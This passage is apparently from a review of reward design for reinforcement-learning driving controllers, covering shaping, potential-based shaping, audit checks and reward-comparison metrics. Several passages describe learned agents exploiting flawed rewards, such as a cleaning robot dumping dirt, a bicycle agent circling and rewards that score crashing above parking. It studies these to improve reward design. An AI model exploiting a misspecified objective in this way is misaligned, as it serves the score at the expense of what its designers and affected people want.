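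Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe one of the project's learned controllers. They trained it in a simulation with a recorded leader from the I-24 motorway near Nashville, one controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The reward subtracts four penalties at each step:

- 0.06 times the average energy use of the 25 cars
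- 0.02 times the square of the controlled car's acceleration
- 0.6 if its gap is outside set limits
- 0.005 times its time headway in seconds, when the gap exceeds 10 m and the speed exceeds 1 m/s.

The energy term is closest to the goal. Lichtlé and colleagues calculate it at every step because a single score at the end of a drive makes learning harder. The acceleration term is for comfort, and it also gives the learner a second, simpler signal associated with low fuel use. With only these two terms, a car could score well but uselessly by staying parked, since it would burn little fuel and never accelerate. A moving car could also lower both penalties by keeping an extremely large or small gap. The third term rules out these extreme gaps, and the fourth discourages needlessly large gaps within the allowed range.

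The limits on the gap depend on speed. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap must stay between 30 and 180 m. Outside that range, a fixed rule takes over, braking fully if the gap is too small and accelerating fully if it is too large. The 0.6 penalty therefore also trains the network not to rely on that rule, and is more than three times the penalty for full braking. Within the limits, accelerating at 1 m/s² reduces the reward as much as four extra seconds of headway, so the network can keep a large gap to avoid speed changes with little penalty.

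Lichtlé and colleagues then simulated 200 vehicles, eight of them driven by the learned controller. On the recording with the most stop-and-go driving, average miles per gallon rose by 20 per cent across all the vehicles, or by 15 per cent when other drivers could change lanes. In free-flowing traffic without lane changes, the gain was 4 per cent.

In the test with lane changes, energy use fell, but 5 per cent fewer vehicles got through. The reward has no direct term for the number of vehicles that pass, only the small penalty on headway. Allowing larger gaps saved more energy but usually let fewer vehicles through.

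In November 2022, the consortium also tested its approach on a real road, I-24, using 100 cars with learned controllers. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team developed the deployed algorithms, including their rewards. The test suggests energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars, according to *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers.

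This strongly supports the general idea that a car can learn to drive for the benefit of those behind it, but it is weaker evidence for the four-term formula. The summary describes the approach as compatible with standard cruise control, whereas Lichtlé and colleagues' network sets the acceleration directly. They list a cruise-control version as further research. A field test of a complete system also cannot show how much each reward term contributed.

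*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) tests whether such behaviour carries over to different vehicles. It rewards the car for following smoothly and damping oscillations. Its simulation varies the car's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip, which the earlier point-mass simulations left out.

### Removing one term at a time

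The most direct way to measure what a reward term contributes is an ablation, which means removing the term, retraining and comparing the results. Such tests seem to be rare in car following. Zhu et al., Hart et al. and Lichtlé et al. all explain why they chose their terms, but none reports training the same controller with one term removed. Das and Won varied a threshold inside a term, and Shi, Ai and colleagues changed the observations along with the reward.

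Zhu and colleagues' reward formula implies that, without the headway term, training would give the car no incentive to follow at all. No drive could earn more than zero, and a parked car would earn exactly zero because it has no jerk and is not closing on anything.

The other two cases are harder to predict. Removing the TTC term might change little while the safety check is in place. Removing the jerk term would probably make the car catch up more abruptly, but a headway target already smooths ordinary following. Only an experiment could show how much roughness would remain.

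*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) provides a model for such an experiment from traffic-signal control. It removes the terms for waiting time and queue length from the reward and trains a separate controller on each version of the reward under identical conditions. Each controller then runs for 24 simulated hours with normal traffic, 15 per cent more traffic and 15 per cent less.

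## Should a reward describe good driving or only measure its results?

A designer who adds terms for headway, jerk and gap limits builds an idea of good driving into the reward. The standard textbooks advise caution about this. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, recommends scoring an agent by "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than by "how one thinks the agent should behave". Knox and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto's standard reinforcement learning text gives almost the same advice.

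Russell and Norvig give the example of a cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It can get the highest score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning the floor again. People want a clean floor, and picking up dirt is only the usual way to get one. Awarding one point per clean square at each time step removes the incentive to dump the dirt.

The same reasoning counts against many reward terms that describe how to drive. Keeping to the middle of the lane usually goes with good driving, but a car rewarded for it will keep to the middle even when another position would be better.

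### Hints that backfire

Rewarding how a car drives, rather than what it achieves, is a form of reward shaping. It is tempting in driving because much of a drive's value comes only at the end. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed.

A penalty for changing lanes, one of their examples, discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is behaving erratically. In a reward by Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), the car gets one point every two seconds, minus its relative deviation from a desired speed, minus 0.01 if it changes lanes. This reward has no term for gaps or collisions. The car therefore loses 0.01 points by moving away from a swerving driver, and gains nothing unless the move also brings it closer to its desired speed.

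Min, Kim and Huh (2019) penalise a collision by 10 points and a lane change by 0.25. Counting only those two terms, changing lanes is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 2.5 percentage points. A sensible human driver would change lanes for a much smaller reduction.

In another example, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) used the reward v(cos α − d) in a racing game, where v is the car's speed along the track, α the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the middle of the road. If d is in metres, a car pointing straight ahead 1 m from the middle gets no reward at any speed. Jaritz and colleagues reported that their cars missed the best line partly because they always steered to stay in the centre.

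The loss can be large. Suppose a right-angled bend has a radius of 50 m along the middle of the road, with room for the car to move 4 m to either side. The car can follow an arc with a radius of 73 m if it enters wide, cuts to the inside and leaves wide. The highest speed the tyres allow is proportional to the square root of the radius, so the car can take the bend 21 per cent faster. Jaritz and colleagues also tried a reward that penalises only the distance beyond the edge of the road, which leaves the car free to take this line.

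### Trading one real goal for another

Goals that people do care about can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that fuel and collisions both belong in the true objective. With the right weights, a car does worse on one only when doing better on the other is worth more. Avoiding a collision is worth so much more than the fuel that the fuel penalty should hardly affect how often the car crashes.

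Expressing fuel use and the risk of death in dollars makes them comparable. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one death. At that value, burning an extra ten cents' worth of fuel is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a death by more than about 1 in 116 million.

This defence holds only if the weights are correct. Overweighting fuel can do as much harm as rewarding lane centring. But fuel has some correct weight above zero, whereas a pure hint should not influence the final policy.

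A simple inequality limits the harm that a hint can do. Let U be a policy's average return from the terms that people care about, and H its average return from the hint. Training seeks the highest U + H. If policy A has the highest U and policy B the highest U + H, then U(B) + H(B) is at least U(A) + H(A), so

U(A) − U(B) ≤ H(B) − H(A).

The loss is therefore no larger than the extra hint reward that B collects. With the 0.01 penalty, a policy that makes ten fewer lane changes collects 0.1 points more, so it can lose at most 0.1 points elsewhere, the equivalent of driving 10 per cent below the desired speed for one two-second step. Such a small hint is almost harmless if the other terms cover everything that matters. But the reward by Huegle and colleagues has no collision term, so the inequality gives no protection against crashes.

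### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give hints without any such loss. They were responding to failures like the following one. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 m. Klassen (2016) quotes this example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper.

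In the safe method, which Ng and colleagues base on potentials, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, to indicate how promising it is. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state brings a bonus, and moving back takes it away again. Over a drive of T steps, from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

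[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the drive began. The hint therefore changes every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

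Lane centring shows how this works. Let Φ be minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, and let γ be 0.99. A car starts in the centre, moves 1 m to the side, stays there for one step and then returns. (A real car would need more steps to move that far.)

| Step | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 m to the side | 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99 | −0.9900 |
| Stays there | 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 | 0.0099 |
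| Returns to the centre | 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.9801 |
| Total | | 0 |

An ordinary penalty of one point per metre at each step would have reduced the car's discounted return by 1.99 points. With the potential, the learner still gets immediate feedback when it drifts from the centre, but a racing car loses nothing overall by using the whole road.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the reward, except one that only rescales it, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen notes that the method also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters because training seldom finds the exact optimum. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) studies the same question for learners that receive a separate score for each objective.

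Potentials also fit the advice that Knox and colleagues take from Sutton and Barto, which is to put knowledge about effective behaviour into the learner's starting policy or value estimates. Many algorithms store an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proved that adding the potential to these algorithms' starting estimates has the same effect as giving the extra rewards during training.

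Because of this equivalence, a badly chosen potential can slow learning even though it can't change the best policy. Starting estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In complex systems, the speed-up from potential-based shaping may also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found only marginally faster learning. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weights than ordinary shaping terms, which made them easier to tune.

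### When a real preference cancels out

Rewards from a potential cancel out, which makes them safe as hints but the wrong tool for anything that people value in itself. For example, the reward in the original CARLA experiments, as Knox and colleagues describe it, has a pavement term of −2 times the *change* in the proportion of the car that overlaps the pavement. A car that drives fully onto the pavement loses 2 points but gets them back when it leaves.

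Without discounting, a car loses no reward by driving onto the pavement and back off. With a discount factor of 0.99, which a CARLA co-author thought was the likely value, a car that leaves the pavement after ten steps loses only 0.19 points. It earns a point for each metre of progress, so a shortcut across the pavement increases its total reward if it saves 20 cm. The term for collision damage does not have this flaw, because damage never decreases.

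Designers can thus use potentials to tell hints from goals by asking whether a term could cancel out over the whole drive without defeating its purpose. If it could, the term is a hint; otherwise, it measures something the designer wants and belongs in the reward itself.

### Comfort and fuel are results too

The textbook rule that a reward should measure results still allows many terms for how a car drives, because the way it drives affects people. Passengers feel jerky driving, owners pay for the fuel, and other road users bear some of the risk. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig's suggested measures for an automated taxi include fuel consumption, wear, passenger comfort, traffic violations and disturbance to other drivers.

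Even Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot needs a reward term for how it behaves. If its score counts only clean squares, the robot can keep moving back and forth after it has finished cleaning without losing a point. With a penalty of one point per movement, the robot scores higher if it stops. Russell and Norvig also suggest penalties for electricity use and noise.

Knox and colleagues apply the rule in the same way. They are confident that four of the 19 publications contain no shaping. One of these, by Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), has a smoothness term that subtracts 0.1 points at every step in which the car accelerates or brakes.

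That smoothness term measures a real concern, but crudely. If the car could choose how hard to brake, slowing down by 3 m/s would lose it 1 point at 3 m/s², which takes ten steps, and 3 points at a gentler 1 m/s², which takes thirty. The term would then favour the harsher braking.

Task terms, which leave out the manner of driving, can also reward a method instead of a result. Min, Kim and Huh give the car 0.5 points for each vehicle it overtakes, although passengers want to arrive sooner and gain nothing from the overtaking itself. Progress along the route is a better measure, but still imperfect. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same average progress, but they would much rather use the one that cancels.

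### Sorting the common terms

A useful way to test a reward term is to imagine two drives that differ only in what it measures and ask whether anyone would care about the difference.

| Term | Would anyone care if all else were equal? | Result or hint |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk | Yes, passengers feel it | Result |
| Energy use | Yes, the owner pays and others breathe the exhaust | Result |
| Speed limit | Yes, speeding is an offence even on an empty road | Result |
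| Lane centring | No, provided the car stays safely in its lane | Hint |
| Steering angle | No, passengers feel the sideways force | Hint |
| Headway | In part | Both |

The answers depend on the circumstances. Jerk matters much less in an empty car, and energy use matters more when energy costs more. Centring can even be the task for a controller that only has to keep its lane, since Li and colleagues describe lane keeping as tracking the centreline or a reference path. Knox and colleagues are more doubtful about a controller by Wang, Li and Chan (2019) that receives a command to be in a particular lane. They lean towards calling its centring term shaping, because the command does not require the car to be exactly in the middle.

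Whether a reward term counts as shaping can also depend on the law. Aradi, Becsi and Gaspar (2018) reward a car for staying in the right-hand lane when that lane is free. Some US states require drivers to do this, so Knox and colleagues conclude that the term is shaping in some places but not in others.

Measuring lawfulness is difficult even where the law is clear. An offence may lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one unit. The offender's penalties also don't include the burden on other people, such as the work of the police.

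Steering angle is a poor measure of passenger discomfort. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) subtract half the square of the steering angle, in radians, from the reward. Suppose a car with its axles 2.7 m apart turns its front wheels by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The penalty is 0.005 points at any speed, but the sideways acceleration is a mild 0.9 m/s² at 5 m/s and would be 8.4 m/s² at 15 m/s, close to the limit of ordinary tyres. A penalty on sideways acceleration would measure the discomfort directly.

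### Safety margins

Headway is the hardest term to classify. Suppose two cars arrive at the same time without crashing, but one kept a headway of half a second and the other kept 2 seconds. The results look the same, but the first car took a greater risk. A designer who judges policies by their average results over many drives can argue that a collision penalty already accounts for that risk. Knox and colleagues therefore count terms for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping.

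Such terms can be poor guides to risk. J. Wang and colleagues (2020) add 0.02 points for each metre of distance ahead or behind to the closest vehicle, up to 20 m. Increasing the distance from 2 to 7 m earns 0.1 points, and so does increasing it from 15 to 20 m, although the extra room matters far more when the vehicles are close. (They measure between the centres of the cars, so the shorter distances may already mean a collision.)

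A collision penalty can teach a car to keep its distance only if collisions occur in training. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s reacts after half a second and can brake at 6 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the following car needs a gap of less than 1 m to avoid a crash. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be 18 m. A simulator that replays ordinary traffic may contain no braking that hard, so a car trained in it would not learn to keep the extra 17 m.

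Potential-based shaping would not help, because it preserves the best policy for the simulated traffic, and that policy follows the car ahead too closely. The designer has good reason to change the best policy because the simulator leaves out a danger the designer knows about. Knox and colleagues allow exceptions to the textbook rule if the designer can justify them, and this is a strong case for one.

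People also value a safety margin for reasons other than the risk of a crash. Knox and colleagues describe passengers who are frightened when a driver brakes later than they would like. The driver has seen the hazard and the situation is safe, but for a moment the passengers can't be sure of that. A car that passes very close to a cyclist may frighten them just as much, even if the car's control is perfect.

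Fear is harder to measure than headway. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate each ride, but warn that self-reports are biased and that constant surveys may annoy people. Repeat use of the service might be better evidence, but it would not reflect the fear of people outside the car.

A designer who combines a collision penalty with a headway term may count the same risk twice. Knox and colleagues recommend separating the shared part of overlapping terms so that each outcome counts once. For headway, this would mean one term for how threatening the gap feels and another for any crash risk that the simulator misses. The crash-risk term could shrink as the simulator came to include more emergencies, but the term for perceived threat would still be needed in a perfect simulation.

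## How can a driving reward be tested?

Asking whether people care about each term helps a designer choose what to put in a reward, but it does not show whether the finished formula ranks whole drives correctly. The usual test is to train a car on the reward and watch how it drives. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can make a good reward look bad if the learning algorithm fails to maximise it, or a bad reward look good if the test conditions happen to hide its faults.

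Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist. People would most like it to overtake with plenty of room, but if it can't, they would rather it waited than squeezed past. A reward that ranks squeezing past above waiting still produces the right behaviour on a wide road, because it also ranks overtaking with plenty of room first. The fault appears only when the road is too narrow for that, and the car squeezes past instead of waiting.

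### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions, most of which don't require training a model. They applied the checks to the 19 publications in their review and studied ten of these in depth, usually after asking the researchers for missing details.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward hints at how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the eight of these studied in depth discussed a guarantee |
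| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained car does something bad that raises its return | One subtle case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that people care about | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
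| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until training worked | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the full reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rule | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first five checks means that the reward has a flaw. Redundancy, trial-and-error design and an incomplete description are only warnings.

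The check for missing attributes is the most relevant to how the car drives, but also the most subjective. Knox and colleagues compared each reward with their own list of what matters in a drive. They concede that someone could read a penalty on time and acceleration as a rough measure of fuel use.

To confirm a loophole, they suggest taking a drive that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of each version. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour. They found no spectacular loopholes in the driving literature and suspect that designers had already removed them by tuning the reward. The check depends on somebody noticing the behaviour, which is harder when a car only brakes a little late.

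### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for only nine of the ten rewards, because cars could not collide in the tenth study. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

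The original CARLA reward can score a crash higher than staying parked. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage, so it ends with about 501 points, while a parked car earns nothing. In a reward by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020), a crash subtracts one point, as much as the car earns in a tenth of a second of ideal driving.

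A car trained on these rewards will not necessarily crash on purpose. Completing the CARLA route earns 1,003 points, and a car that crashes halfway loses the points it would have earned on the second half. The fault matters most when the car cannot drive safely, as in thick fog, and the only choice is between a risky trip and no trip. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world safety standards.

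The same method can test whether a reward accounts for how the car drives. If a reward gives one point per metre, a steady drive and a lurching one over the same distance earn the same return, although people would prefer the steady one. This shows, without any training, that the reward is missing a comfort term.

### The break-even crash rate

A reward can rank these drives correctly and still penalize crashes far too little. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same average return.

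Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, loses c points if it crashes halfway, and earns nothing if it stays parked. A successful trip returns 10 and a crash returns 5 − c. If c is 3, the crash returns 2 and scores higher than staying parked. If c is 20, the crash returns −15 and correctly scores lower.

Now let p be the probability of arriving safely. Driving and parking are equally good when

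10p + (5 − c)(1 − p) = 0.

The number of successful trips per crash is then p / (1 − p) = (c − 5) / 10. Those trips cover c − 5 km and the crashed trip adds 5 km, so the car drives c km per crash. At that distance, the reward for driving equals the penalty for one crash. With c at 20, p is 0.6, and driving earns more reward than parking if the car crashes less than once every 20 km.

Only two of the nine rewards ranked parking above the crash. One, by Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018), is for crossing a junction. It gives 1 point for getting across and takes away 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. The break-even probability of success is

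p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835,

or about five successful crossings per crash. The crossing is only 20 m long, so the reward favours driving as long as the car covers more than 0.11 km per crash.

The other, by Cai, Luo and colleagues, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in m/s, and the estimate assumes a crash at only 1.35 m/s. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash, but their result of 1.02 km follows from the formula's value, about −2,342.) For a crash at 10 m/s, with nothing else changed, the break-even point would be about 45 km.

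For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers have collisions that the police record. Cai and colleagues' reward was the strictest of the nine, yet it would favour driving even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. This implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per crash. Knox and colleagues assumed that alcohol raises the risk 37-fold, so a sober driver of that age covers roughly 75,000 km per crash. To require the car to be even as safe as the sober teenager, the penalty c in the example above would have to be 75,000 points.

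These figures are rough, and distance per crash does not measure how severe the crashes are. But the gap is so large that better estimates are unlikely to close it.

### Would a realistic penalty keep the car parked?

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained car may crash every 100 m. With a penalty of 75,000 points per crash, it would gain 1 point per kilometre for progress and lose 750,000 for crashes. It would correctly learn to stay still, and so never get the practice it needs to drive better. By the break-even rule, driving would score higher than staying still only if the penalty were below 0.1 points per crash.

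Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem, which designers should not solve by changing the goal. The size of penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it currently drives, but the harm done by a crash does not. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or using safe forms of shaping. Another option is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, so that the car finishes training on the correct reward.

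They left testing these remedies to future work. A realistic penalty also makes safety improvements hard to measure. At 60 km/h, a car that crashes once every 75,000 km drives 1,250 hours between crashes, so it takes thousands of simulated hours to tell whether a policy change has made the car safer.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues accept this practice for hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. Otherwise, the resulting reward may work only with one algorithm and one set of training conditions.

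In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested whether this happens in a simple grid game called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

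In one study, researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed one training setting, such as the discount factor, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared rankings across four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.25. One reward produced a total score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

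The scores covered all of training, so they partly reflect how fast each agent learned. A ranking of the final policies might have been more stable. Still, if driving rewards behave similarly, using another algorithm could change the result of a comparison between a narrow reward and a fuller one. Experiments with only one algorithm are therefore weak evidence about which reward is better in general.

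Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same game. For 16 of them, the best policy under their final reward failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that one of their discarded rewards did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because one such result among three algorithms and several discarded rewards is enough.

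The most common cause of a wrong reward was scoring each moment separately. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was a fairly good state and gave it 0.3 points. The agent collected those points at every step, so its best policy was to stand at the water and keep drinking. A driving reward that gives points for every smooth second has the same weakness, because a car can collect them by staying parked.

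### Agreement with people's rankings

Comparing one pair of drives gives a yes or a no. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to many pairs and produce a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of drives, and the reward ranks the same drives by their returns. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

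where P is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their driving example, a safe trip returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a policy that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes, for an average return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky policy above parking, while a person would probably prefer parking. The two rankings disagree on that pair and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

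Leaving out terms for how the car drives also lowers the coefficient. Suppose a person ranks four pairs of drives, and the reward agrees on three but gives equal returns to a smooth and a jerky drive. The coefficient is then 3 / √(4 × 3), or 0.87. A missing smoothness term lowers the coefficient only if the person has ranked a pair that differs in smoothness. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, so tolerating a crash in every tenth trip lowers it no more than misjudging two slightly different rides.

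Calculating the coefficient requires no training, unlike testing a reward by watching a trained car. The coefficient also does not change when the reward is rescaled or, for drives with the same starting conditions, when potential-based shaping is added. Because these changes can affect how fast a car learns, a reward can have a perfect coefficient and still be hard to train on.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the game Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The rankings came from the game's true score, so they were more consistent than a real person's would be. The test also left out the time a person would need to rank drives.

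A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see which flight in each pair an expert preferred and what return their reward gave it, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on rewards from those six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within them. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed on the pad every time.

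More complex tasks may require more comparisons. In the grid game, scores based on 12 ranked runs, or 66 pairs, closely matched scores based on 1,200. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to filter out weak candidates from the reward functions a language model had written for a racing game. It took about 100 comparisons for the coefficient to predict clearly better than chance which reward would train the preferred driver. Their main experiment collected at most 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little.

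A high coefficient also means only that the reward matches the rankings, whatever those rankings favour. In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues adapted the coefficient to learn reward weights for Gran Turismo from ranked races. The collision penalty fell almost to zero when the rankings favoured aggressive driving, and rose to nearly five times its default when they favoured timid driving. Both rewards matched their rankings, but only the second would be acceptable on a public road.

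### Distance from a reference reward

If designers already had a reward they trusted, they could compare new ones with it directly. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure for this called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Adding a potential to R changes the averages by exactly the opposite amount, so C stays the same. EPIC then evaluates both adjusted rewards on a large sample of transitions and calculates their correlation ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

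Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much return, measured by the reference reward, a car can lose by training on the other reward instead. The limit is proportional to the distance between the two rewards divided by 1 − γ, and it grows when the sample covers the trained car's behaviour poorly.

The distance between two rewards depends on which events the sample covers, which is a serious weakness for driving. Suppose two rewards differ only in their crash penalties, 20 points in one and 75,000 in the other. If the sample contains no crashes, the distance between them is zero, even though driving breaks even at 20 km per crash under the first reward and 75,000 km per crash under the second.

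Random sampling can also produce impossible transitions, such as a car moving from a motorway to a car park in a tenth of a second. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward may give such transitions meaningless values because its training data did not include them.

The correlation can also depend mostly on something the car does not control. Suppose one reward gives a point for smooth driving and another takes a point away for it. Both also add 1,000 points if a traffic light turns green and subtract 1,000 if it turns red, with equal chances whatever the car does. The lights have no effect on which policy is best, but they make the two rewards almost perfectly correlated. EPIC therefore measures a small distance between them, even though they call for opposite driving styles. *STARC* (2023) proves that every measure built like EPIC has this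 kind of weakness.

The greatest obstacle is finding a reference reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and an expert's reward may be a poor substitute. Ma and colleagues compared rewards for Gran Turismo with one that experts had refined for a champion-level driver. A reward's similarity to the experts' reward had almost no relation to the race results of the cars trained on it. In three of ten runs, Ma and colleagues' final driver finished higher on average than the expert-designed one.

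### Inside the network

Researchers can also examine how a reward changes what a trained network processes. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks with the same design and training data. At each step, each network receives 280 pieces of information about the car itself, other road users, the road, traffic lights and the planned route. It gives each piece an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1.

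The basic reward takes away a point for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. The minimal reward adds 0.2 points for each step with forward progress and subtracts 0.2 for being off the route. The complete reward adds 0.2 points for comfort and subtracts a small amount for speeding and up to 0.2 points when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

Knox and colleagues' parking comparison is easy to apply here. At ten steps per second, a car that crashes halfway through an eight-second drive earns 7 points under the minimal reward, while a parked car earns nothing. Under the complete reward, the crash earns at most 15 points and parking earns 16, if standing still counts as comfortable. The complete reward therefore ranks parking above crashing, but by as little as one point. A successful drive earns up to 32 points, so driving would still earn more on average than parking,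 even with several crashes for every success.

The three networks were all between 96.7 and 97.4 per cent accurate in simulated driving, so we can learn little from accuracy about what the extra terms do. Their attention differed much more. The planned route received 7.1 per cent of the attention under the basic reward, 33.5 per cent under the minimal one and 16.4 per cent under the complete one. Other road users received 4.2 per cent under the minimal reward and 5.6 per cent under the complete one.

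Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that the penalty for a low time to collision trains the network to attend to other road users even when there is no danger. In 16 of 26 scenarios with enough calm driving to compare, the network with the complete reward attended to them more during calm periods, by an average of 151 per cent. That average excludes the other ten, where the difference was absent or reversed. The complete reward also added comfort and speeding terms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the time-to-collision penalty. The figures for the basic reward come from only three scenarios.

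Attention weights show where a network takes its information from, but not necessarily what determines its decisions. In this sample, more attention to other road users also did not bring fewer failures. The network trained with the complete reward collided or left the road in 8 of its 50 drives, ending them early, while the one trained with the minimal reward finished all 50.

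## Does training at larger scale make detailed rewards unnecessary?

With enough simulated practice, a car may learn to drive without hints such as a reward for lane centring. But practice gives it no incentive to drive smoothly if smoothness doesn't affect the reward.

### Rewarding progress along the route

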